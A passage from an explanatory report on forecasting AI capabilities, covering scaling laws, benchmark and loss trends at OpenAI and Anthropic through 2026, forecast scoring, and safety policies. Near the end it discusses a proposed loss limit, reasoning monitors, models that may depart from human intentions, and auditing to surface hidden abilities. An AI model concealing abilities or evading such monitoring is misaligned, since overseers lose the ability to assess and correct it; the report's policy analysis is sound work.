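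Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they were fitted mostly to models that predate reasoning training. The forecast for the simple scaffold did turn out too low. Newer models had probably learned to plan and correct their own mistakes, which earlier models needed an elaborate scaffold to do. The high forecast may have been too high because its S-curve rises to 100%, a score that faulty tests can make impossible to reach. The 33-point gap between the two forecasts was also an extrapolation, since it assumed that scaffolds would matter as much for new models as for old ones.

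### Fixing the setup and reporting a curve

A forecaster can freeze one version of the scaffold, including its prompts, tools and rules for submitting answers. If the scaffold later changes, running an older model with the new scaffold shows how much of an improvement came from the scaffold. For example, if the old model scores 30% with the old scaffold and 45% with the new one, and the new model scores 60% with the new scaffold, then 15 points of the 30-point gain come from the scaffold. The old model may benefit less from the new scaffold than the new model does, so running the new model with the old scaffold is a useful second check.

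The forecast should give scores at several budgets spanning the range that users can afford. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. Reporting the cost in dollars also helps, because tokenisers differ. To check whether a curve has levelled off, they compare the scores at the maximum budget and at half of it. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, it is gaining 3 points per doubling, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. They count less than 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau. If the curve is still rising, the score is only a lower bound.

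AISI also reports the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and usually falls as the budget grows. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A forecast of everyday use should focus on budgets near the point where the cost per success is lowest, while a forecast of what a well-funded attacker could do should include much larger budgets.

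Finally, somebody may improve the scaffold after the model's release. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning for such improvements typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, which means many people besides the developer can make them. For dangerous abilities, they suggest leaving a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level considered hazardous. A compute-equivalent gain can be used to set the size of the buffer. On the invented test, a model with 100 times the compute of the largest pilot scores 53% at release. If better techniques are equivalent to tripling its compute each year, the forecast for the same model rises to about 60% after one year and 66% after two.

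## Forecasting from public models and release dates

Outsiders seldom have pilot runs. They see finished models from many developers, trained on different data with different methods, and often have to guess how much compute each one used. They can still fit the models' scores against training compute or release date, but neither fit holds the training pipeline fixed, and a fit against release date also leaves out compute.

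### Scaling laws from public models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) builds scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any new ones. Some developers get far more out of the same compute than others, so a plain chart of scores against compute was too scattered to use. The paper therefore estimates each model's general ability first, then relates that ability to compute.

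The analysis starts with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the columns repeat much of the same information. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. In this data, the first sum accounted for about 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%, so three numbers could replace a model's whole row of scores.

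Call the first of these numbers S. Within one model family, such as Llama 2, S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ·log C + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν. An S-curve shared by all families then converts S into the score on a harder test.

Suppose family X has ability S = 1.5·(log₁₀ C − 22), where C is training compute in FLOP, and family Y reaches the same ability with about a third of the compute, so that S = 1.5·(log₁₀ C − 21.5). The score on the harder test is 1/(1 + exp(4 − 2S)). At 10^23 FLOP, X scores 27% and Y scores 62%, so a single curve of score against compute would misestimate both. Using X's own constants, the formula predicts that X will score 88% at 10^24 FLOP. A forecaster needs at least two models from family X to estimate those constants, but can use results from every family to fit the S-curve that relates ability to score.

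Ruan and colleagues used fits to weaker models to predict the scores of stronger ones, including GPT-4's scores on agent tests. The GPT-4 prediction relied on its scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they could make it only because the model already existed. For an untrained model, the forecaster also has to assume that the developer will keep the model family's training recipe and that scores on ordinary benchmarks will keep the same relation to scores on the harder test. Reasoning training broke the first assumption for OpenAI's models, and training on benchmark-style questions can break the second.

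### The best score attainable at a given compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask how well a post-trained model can do given its base model's pretraining compute. They collected scores for about 5,000 existing open models and tested more than 2,000 newer ones.

The highest score at each level of compute would be a poor guide, because such collections are full of outliers. The team instead fitted an S-curve that 98% of models should fall below:

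q(z) = y₀ + L/(1 + exp(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, y₀ + L is its ceiling, and a and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. The fit weights each point by which a model's score exceeds the curve 49 times as heavily as each point by which a score falls short. This pushes the curve up to the intended level, whereas an ordinary fit would run through the middle of the data.

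The team tested whether the boundary is stable over time by sorting models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the rest covering each quarter through March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period's models and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it.

| Test | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the boundary move? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% | Somewhat |
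| BBH (hard tasks from BIG-Bench) | 70.0% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56.3% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest competition problems) | 53.9% | Clearly |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Little |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 42.4% | Little |

On the four stable tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is weak evidence for the curve, because the share can't exceed 100%, so even a curve that predicted a perfect score for every model would miss by only two points. The fitting error also stayed steady, which is better evidence because it penalises a curve for being too high. Averaged over the six tests, that error was 21% lower for the S-curve than for a constant that ignored compute, a smaller improvement than one might expect from a scaling law.

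The boundary moved most on MATH Level 5, where more newer models than expected beat the curve fitted to models from before July 2024. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Post-training therefore adds a lot on the two tests where the boundary moved, which suggests that better post-training moved it.

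The check covered only compute levels found in both periods. It shows that a boundary can last for a few months, but not that the boundary extends to larger models. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary at every level of compute. They suggest detecting this by watching for too many new models above the curve.

Training compute has become a weaker guide to capability at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 an ECI score of 150.0 and GPT-4.5 a score of 137.2, so a forecast based on training compute would have ranked them in the wrong order. Compute estimates may also be inaccurate. McCandlish says that people often overestimate how much compute Claude models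 took to train, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run.

### What a trend by release date mixes together

A calendar trend avoids guesses about compute by leaving it out. The slope then combines everything that changed from one year to the next. As a rough model, let b be the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds to a score, and let each g be the yearly growth from one source, in tenfold steps:

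yearly gain = b·(g for compute + g for algorithms + g for data + g for post-training)

Suppose the score rises by b = 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Each year, compute grows fourfold (0.60 of a tenfold step). Better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute (0.30), better data as multiplying it by 1.5 (0.18), and better post-training as tripling it (0.48). Together, these raise the score by 15.6 points a year. If the developer stops increasing compute, the score rises by only 9.6 points a year, and extending the old trend for two years will overestimate it by 12 points.

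Past data is a poor guide to the separate terms because compute and methods improved together. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an early attempt to separate them, concluded that growing compute had contributed more than better algorithms. It estimated that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given performance every 2 to 22 months or so. That range is equivalent to anything from a 64-fold improvement a year to a 1.5-fold one. The terms may not be separable, because a halt in compute growth would also slow the gains from the scale-dependent algorithms that Davidson describes.

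### The 2024 change in the ECI trend

Trends over calendar time also change slope. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year. In a related Epoch AI analysis, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

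A forecaster who missed the change in pace would have underestimated Gemini 3 Pro's score by about 13 points. According to Ivanov, Epoch's method gives a recent trend of 16.6 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 8.7 points a year. GPT-4 Turbo held the record in April 2024 with 127.3, and a line rising from there at the old pace would have reached 141 by November 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that month, and it scored 154.

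The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence of a general speedup than it seems. Both measures rely on benchmark results for many of the same models, and if developers trained heavily on tasks like those in the benchmarks, both would have risen. Progress in abilities that are harder to test might have sped up less.

The industry record can also obscure how fast individual developers are progressing. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI doubled its pace once, in 2024, and Anthropic did so once, in late 2025. Each then took the lead, so its trend became the industry's. A forecaster who counted these as two accelerations of the frontier would expect progress four times as fast as before 2024, although each developer had only doubled its own pace.

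### OpenAI's loss series

These are some of the base-model losses that OpenAI published in November 2026, as 机器之心 and overfeed.news report them:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

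Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The slope is 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year after, which is 7.1 times as steep. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, which was sensible because the chart places released models at their release dates, often months after pretraining ended, but places the unreleased one at the date of its evaluation.

The ratio is much less certain than the fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The earlier slope is so close to zero that small changes to it greatly change the ratio. With the later slope fixed at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 would give about 10.

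A straight line also fits the years before 2026 poorly. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz notes that it hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss OpenAI did not match again until GPT-5.5. The near-constant loss from 2023 to 2025 therefore needs explaining as much as the fall in 2026 does.

Only OpenAI could have used these figures for a forecast in 2025, because it had not yet published them. Starting from GPT-4.5's loss, the slope of 0.022 predicts a loss of 0.84 in November 2026. Starting from GPT-4o's, it predicts 0.85. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.08 to 0.09 lower than these predictions. Starting from GPT-4.5 at the old pace, OpenAI would not have reached 0.761 until 2030 or 0.732 until late 2031.

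### Explaining the fall in 2026

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog. gw considers this the leading hypothesis and cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining came five or six months after Spud, which leaves enough time for another very large run. If the backlog explanation is right, much of the fall won't be repeated, and the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the old ideas and spare compute.

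Extra compute could have produced the break without any change in the scaling law. On the invented curve from the first section, the loss is 0.90 at 10^23 FLOP and 0.82 at 10^24. If a developer trains every base model with 10^23 FLOP for two years and then moves to 10^24 within a year, the loss plotted by date stays flat and then falls suddenly, even though all the models lie on the same smooth curve when plotted by compute. The evidence on GPT-5 fits this explanation, since OpenAI was then focusing on post-training a smaller model. The chart by training FLOP that Raschka asked for would show how much of the fall came from compute.

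AI systems may also have sped up the research. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment to mean that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress. Even if the same were true at OpenAI, doubling a pace of 0.022 a year gives only 0.044. Help from AI also tends to grow gradually as models improve, so it doesn't explain an abrupt break well. It probably contributed, but it can't be the main cause unless it sped up pretraining far more than twofold.

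The remaining possibility is a measurement artefact, because the series may not correct for the change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o that Mowshowitz mentions. If the newer tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on the old tokeniser, and part of the plateau after GPT-4 would be due to the tokeniser change. This could make the earlier slope too shallow and the ratio too high. It would not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again.

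The philosopher Toby Ord has a different worry, that the newer models may simply have trained on more code. Changing the training mixture can have a large effect. In the invented example from earlier, raising the share of code from 25% to 50% cut the loss on code by 0.24, while the loss on web text rose. Ivanov's results for open models, which were similar for code and other text, make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out for OpenAI's private data. The held-out set is small, but every model is tested on the same text, so its size alone is unlikely to create a trend.

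The backlog and the extra compute together are the most likely main cause, because they explain both the quiet years and their sudden end. A tokeniser effect may have exaggerated the ratio.

### Anthropic's series

Anthropic published its own losses two weeks after OpenAI. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the levels are not comparable, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) says that only the slopes can be compared. Comparing slopes can still mislead, because Anthropic's losses are about a third as large as OpenAI's, so the same drop is a much larger share of Anthropic's loss. Percentage changes are fairer, but they would also mislead if the lowest achievable loss were very different for the two sets of code.

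The figures that 机器之心 took from Anthropic's chart allow a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI models at matching dates. Claude 1 and GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and both companies had an unreleased model in November 2026.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | 0.91 to 0.876 (−4%) | 0.313 to 0.279 (−11%) |
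| February 2025 to November 2026 | 0.876 to 0.732 (−16%) | 0.279 to 0.225 (−19%) |

In the first period both losses fell by 0.034, but this was a far larger percentage drop for Anthropic. In the second period the percentages are close. OpenAI's yearly pace rose about fivefold and Anthropic's about twofold, a difference mostly due to OpenAI's slow earlier pace. According to Techkoll, METR similarly concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

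This supports the backlog explanation. If the main cause had been something available to the whole industry, such as help from AI, Anthropic's trend should have changed about as sharply as OpenAI's. A common cause could still explain the twofold change at both companies, with the backlog adding to the change at OpenAI.

Estimates of Anthropic's recent pace depend heavily on which models the forecaster counts. Loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.243 for Opus 5.5 in September, a rate of only 0.017 a year. For the internal models, it fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, a rate of 0.052 a year. The first comparison mixes models of different sizes, and the second covers just three months. The best released model, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237, so an outsider who saw only released models would have missed about half of the fall since April.

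### Why the ECI shows no matching break

METR found no break at the start of 2026 in either the ECI or its own index, the MCI, although a sharp fall in loss should have produced a sharp rise in benchmark scores if loss reflects ability. OpenAI's scores on Anthropic's version of the index also rose steadily, from 149 for o3 in April 2025 to 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. That is about 17 points a year, almost exactly Epoch's trend.

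Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the score rose 10 points as loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, the drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would be worth 51 points. If that gain simply added to the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, GPT-6.2 Astra would score 200 instead of 176. The estimate is fragile because the rate comes from only two models, but errors in the index are unlikely to account for the 24-point difference.

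In a research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use extra output tokens, for example for long reasoning. The ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so using them better can raise scores even when base loss barely changes. On this explanation, most of OpenAI's gain in 2024 and 2025 would have come from better use of tokens, and more of it in 2026 from better base models. To illustrate with invented numbers, the total gain is 17 points a year whether 3 come from the base model and 14 from token use, or 11 from the base model and 6 from token use.

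Pretraining and post-training compete at least in part for the same resources, because a company has to divide its researchers and chips between them. This makes the hypothesis that one slowed down just as the other sped up more plausible than it first appears. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, so the hypothesis in this one is better treated as a prediction to test. If it is right, scores on a benchmark with a small, fixed limit on output tokens should show little acceleration in 2024 and clear acceleration in 2026.

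Noise could hide only a modest break in the trend. Gemini 3 Pro's ECI interval was about 7 points wide. If the yearly rate of increase had doubled in February 2026, scores in November would have been about 12 points above the old line, which would be hard to miss. A 30% increase in the rate would have added less than 4 points, which noise could easily have hidden.

Anthropic's figures are less puzzling, because its ability trend and its loss trend both became roughly twice as steep. In METR's chart, Anthropic's models improve by 29 points a year on the AECI. The blog post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the data also fit a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's assessment rejects a jump with no change in slope. The choice of fit affects a forecast, because extending a line that includes a one-off jump assumes that similar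 jumps will keep happening.

### From a slope to a date

The choice of explanation determines the forecast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI's base models would get there at these dates:

| Assumed pace | Fall per year | Loss of 0.70 | Loss of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | May 2028 | April 2029 |
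| Average since GPT-4 | 0.049 | July 2027 | December 2027 |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | February 2027 | March 2027 |

The dates span more than two years, although all three slopes come from the same series. A forecaster who believes in the backlog should expect a slower rate than the last row's. The first row also looks unlikely, because it assumes that OpenAI will go back to neglecting pretraining. The middle row is a reasonable central guess, but choosing it requires a judgement about causes that the fit can't provide.

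Developers may also change the trend on purpose. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan objects that a developer could raise its measured loss at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Under such limits, a future loss above the trend might reflect slower progress or only a change in how the developer finished the training run.

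## Writing the forecast down, scoring it and using it

The three dates for a loss of 0.70 came from the same series of losses, each with a different assumption about the future. If a forecaster publishes only the date, nobody can later tell whether a miss came from the fitted curve or the assumption. The forecaster has to write the assumption down before the result is known, which takes a few minutes.

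### A written form

The next table shows a completed forecast form for a hypothetical base model trained with 100 times the compute of its largest pilot run. The predicted losses and scores come from Curves A and B and the hypothetical four-choice test used earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Compute | 10^24 FLOP, and no less than 0.8 or more than 1.25 times that (largest pilot: 10^22) |
| Pipeline | The pilots' architecture, optimiser, data mixture, training objective and ratio of tokens to parameters, with no post-training |
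| Test | A frozen copy of the 14,000 questions, in the completion format |
| Scaffold and budget | Five fixed worked examples in the prompt, no tools, one answer per question |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 (90% range: 1.91 to 1.97) |
| Predicted score | 52% (90% range: 43% to 61%) |
| Chance that the conditions hold | Compute 90%, pipeline 80%, test and scaffold 95%; all together 68% |
| Evidence against the loss curve | The conditions hold and the loss is outside its range |
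| Evidence against the S-curve | The conditions hold, the loss is inside its range and the score is outside its own |
| Judge and deadline | A named outsider with access to the training logs; 31 December 2027 |

The two loss curves predict losses of 1.951 and 1.928 at 10^24 FLOP. The permitted variation in compute widens this range to between 1.92 and 1.96, and random differences between runs justify widening it slightly further, to between 1.91 and 1.97. The original S-curve converts those two losses into scores of 61% and 50%. The alternative S-curve, which fitted the pilots almost equally well, gives 43% at a loss of 1.97, so the score range has to extend down to 43%.

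The range spans 18 points because the pilots scored barely above chance, though it may look embarrassingly wide next to some of the published errors. One forecast in ten should miss a 90% range, so a loss of 1.98 would be weak evidence against the curve. A loss of 2.05 would be hard to explain unless the curve was wrong.

Each probability in the form assumes that the conditions before it hold, which matters because conditions tend to fail together. For example, a developer who runs short of chips may also switch to a new data mixture or optimiser to compensate. If the forecast is about an agent, the scaffold entry would also have to specify the token budget and the submission rules.

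### The chance that the conditions fail

Suppose that the developer has promised extra safety tests for any model that scores 60% or more. If the conditions hold, the form implies a chance of about 7% that the model will reach 60%. Someone who has to book the testers needs the overall chance, which also depends on what happens if the conditions fail:

P(outcome) = P(outcome | conditions hold)·P(hold) + P(outcome | conditions fail)·P(fail)

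Developers usually change a pipeline because they expect the new one to be better, so a high score is more likely if the conditions fail. But failure also includes a run that gets too little compute. Say that the chance of reaching 60% is then 45%. The overall chance is

0.07 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.32 = 0.048 + 0.144 = 0.19

The overall chance that the model reaches 60% is 19%, nearly three times the conditional figure. Three quarters of that chance comes from the case in which the conditions fail, so better curve fitting would hardly help. Even if the developer could prove that the model would stay below 60% under the stated conditions, the overall chance would still be 14%.

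A forecaster has to estimate the 45% from judgement, or from how much past changes in data and methods moved scores, because the scaling law doesn't provide it. If 30% and 60% both seem defensible, the overall chance is between 14% and 24%, and the forecast should give that range.

### Void forecasts and wrong ones

If the conditions of a conditional forecast fail, it counts as neither a hit nor a miss, because the forecaster made no prediction about that case. This rule is fair but easy to abuse. Almost every large training run differs from its pilots in some way, so a forecaster who looks for a broken condition after a miss will usually find one.

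A hypothetical forecaster makes 20 forecasts with 90% ranges. Twelve results fall inside the range and eight fall outside. A judge checks the training logs and finds that the conditions failed in six cases, two hits and four misses.

| Rule for voiding | Hits | Misses | Share inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void all six cases where the conditions failed | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Void only the misses among those six | 12 | 4 | 75% |
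| Void every miss | 12 | 0 | 100% |

The honest record is 71%, which means that the forecaster's ranges were too narrow. The last rule would give a perfect record whatever happened, so the record would be uninformative. The middle rule is a less obvious cheat because it keeps the lucky hits. To prevent both, the judge should not see the loss or the score until after deciding whether the conditions held. Only conditions written on the form can void the forecast.

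Two parts of the form can never be void: the probability that the conditions hold, 68% in the example, and the overall probability of 19%, which already allows for the conditions failing. The 68% was a good estimate if the conditions held in 14 of 20 similar cases. A forecaster who expects to void many forecasts therefore has to show this in advance by giving the conditions a low chance of holding, and readers can then give the conditional forecast less weight.

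The Brier score for a forecast of a single event is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The overall forecast of 19% scores 0.66 if the invented model reaches 60% and 0.04 if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence of whether 19% was reasonable, so the score is useful mainly as an average over many forecasts.

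A range needs a rule that rewards both accuracy and narrowness. A common one for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the result fell outside it:

| 90% range | Penalty if the result is 55% | Penalty if the result is 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 56% | 6 | 166 |
| 43% to 61% | 18 | 78 |
| 25% to 100% | 75 | 75 |

The factor of 20 is chosen so that forecasters get the lowest average penalty over many forecasts by stating their ranges honestly. An extremely wide range is never badly wrong, but it receives a penalty of 75 every time.

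### Why most recent forecasts were too slow

Forecasts of loss have the best record. In OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 and Marin's for its largest Delphi model, the pipeline stayed fixed and the curve predicted the loss accurately. Marin's mixture-of-experts model reached a lower loss than the team's registered forecast. That counts as an error in the curve unless the team can name a condition stated in the forecast that was not met.

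Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do have done much worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

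| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

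Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October.

These forecasts gave dates but stated no conditions, so they count as wrong rather than void. Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend also began around when reasoning models appeared, so the old trend's unstated condition, that developers would keep training models in the same way, had failed.

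It also helps to report the two cases separately instead of only the number halfway between them. Suppose the old trend leads to a score of 25% and the new one to 55%, and both seem equally likely. A forecast of 40% is the correct average, but it describes neither case and will probably be 15 points off. "An even chance of about 25% or about 55%" expresses the same beliefs and makes clear that the higher score is possible.

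Todd's other mistake was in the curve. He had not fully appreciated that, with steady progress on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in a year and adds two points a year will predict 8% after two more years. If the score keeps doubling, it will reach 16%. (The doubling has to slow as the score approaches 100%, which is why S-curves are safer than either rule.)

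The largest miss was on whether AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem. Forecasters had no trend to extrapolate, because before 2025 every model would have scored zero on such a test. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86 on the Brier rule, close to the worst possible. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas.

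The agent forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues are harder to classify. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too low, probably because of the change to reasoning training. It still counts as a miss, because they stated a condition about the scaffold but none about training. They made separate forecasts for simple and elaborate scaffolds, so readers can at least rule out the scaffold as the main explanation.

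The misses in Todd's review share a cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen, and they don't show that forecasters should always add more progress. If the trend had slipped back, the same forecasters would all have predicted too much progress. Some forecasts in this period were not too slow. Todd thinks that his median forecast for the revenue of frontier AI companies, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. He and most others also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates that events moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

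### Forecasts in safety policies

A developer that wants safeguards in place before a model becomes dangerous needs to forecast when that will happen. Anthropic's original policy included a "6x scaling buffer", a margin of scale between the models it tested and the level at which they might become dangerous. On the invented test, a sixfold increase in compute would take the 10^24 FLOP model from 53% to 64% on Curve A and from 57% to 70% on Curve B. To use such a buffer, a developer has to know how dangerous abilities grow with compute. In the October 2024 entry of its version history, Anthropic (2026) reported that it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative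 predictions might become necessary.

The policy has since moved away from compute. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A fixed interval rests on an implicit forecast that not too much will change before the next report. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 AECI points a year, or 14 or 15 points in six months, which is almost the gap between GPT-4o and o1. The extra analysis is meant to cover such a jump, but for an internal model Anthropic allows itself 30 days to produce it after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks.

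One of the policy's thresholds depends directly on a forecast. Anthropic will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if it sees or expects progress at twice the baseline rate and automation is a plausible main cause. The baseline is either the rate the company would have expected without much help from AI or the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without such help, whichever is higher. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a combined factor of 81.

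Both parts of this test are hard to apply. The answer to the first depends on the measure, since OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast in 2026 while its ECI trend hardly changed. The second requires estimating what would have happened without AI's help. METR tried to assess this at Anthropic and found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the version the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for forecasts more explicitly. Developers that sign its safety chapter have to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and explain their assumptions. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. A conditional forecast isn't enough, because the estimate has to include the chance that the pipeline will change.

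### A common limit on loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed making loss part of the safety rules. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, with further limits to follow. They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI systems well enough to meet a concrete milestone. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

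Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, so loss can serve as a shared measure of general intelligence however much of the research AI systems do themselves. A limit on loss also has a practical advantage over a limit on compute, which becomes looser as methods improve because the same compute produces a better model. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, preferred loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

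A developer can also forecast loss before a large run, so it would know in advance whether the run was likely to cross the limit. The abilities a model would have at the limit are much harder to predict, as Pachocki admits. A limit at 0.70, for example, would therefore be a place to stop and check, with no guarantee that models with a loss just above it are safe.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover examined a simple version of the proposal. In this version, no developer trains a model with a lower loss for at least a few months. Their objections overlap with Kaplan's.

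The most serious problem is that the limit doesn't cover RL. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan points out that the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. He also expects companies to put more effort into RL if only pretraining is limited, and he thinks RL is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

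They reply that this makes the limit incomplete rather than harmful, because developers who have agreed to one limit can add others for post-training. This is persuasive only if developers add those limits quickly. A company that can't use its researchers and chips for larger pretraining runs can move them to RL the next day, while competitors could take months to reach a new agreement.

Companies might also game the standard. Besides the easy changes to the learning rate that Kaplan describes, Larsen and colleagues mention changing the training objective, for example to predicting several tokens at once, altering the tokeniser, or adding data that worsens the measured loss. Some of these are also legitimate research choices, so it may be unclear what counts as cheating. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability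 the company has hidden. Egregious cases would probably be discovered, and the parties could then amend the standard. Anthropic's tokeniser gives lower losses per token, but this problem seems minor by comparison. According to Davidmanheim, OpenAI staff answered at once that it was easy to adjust for and that they had not proposed a specific rule.

A written forecast could help the auditors. If a developer had to register its pilot runs and a predicted loss before each large run, it would need to explain a final loss well above the prediction. But a developer could evade this check by spoiling the pilots in the same way as the large model, and a forecast accurate to 0.02 would leave room to hide about five months of progress at OpenAI's average pace since GPT-4.

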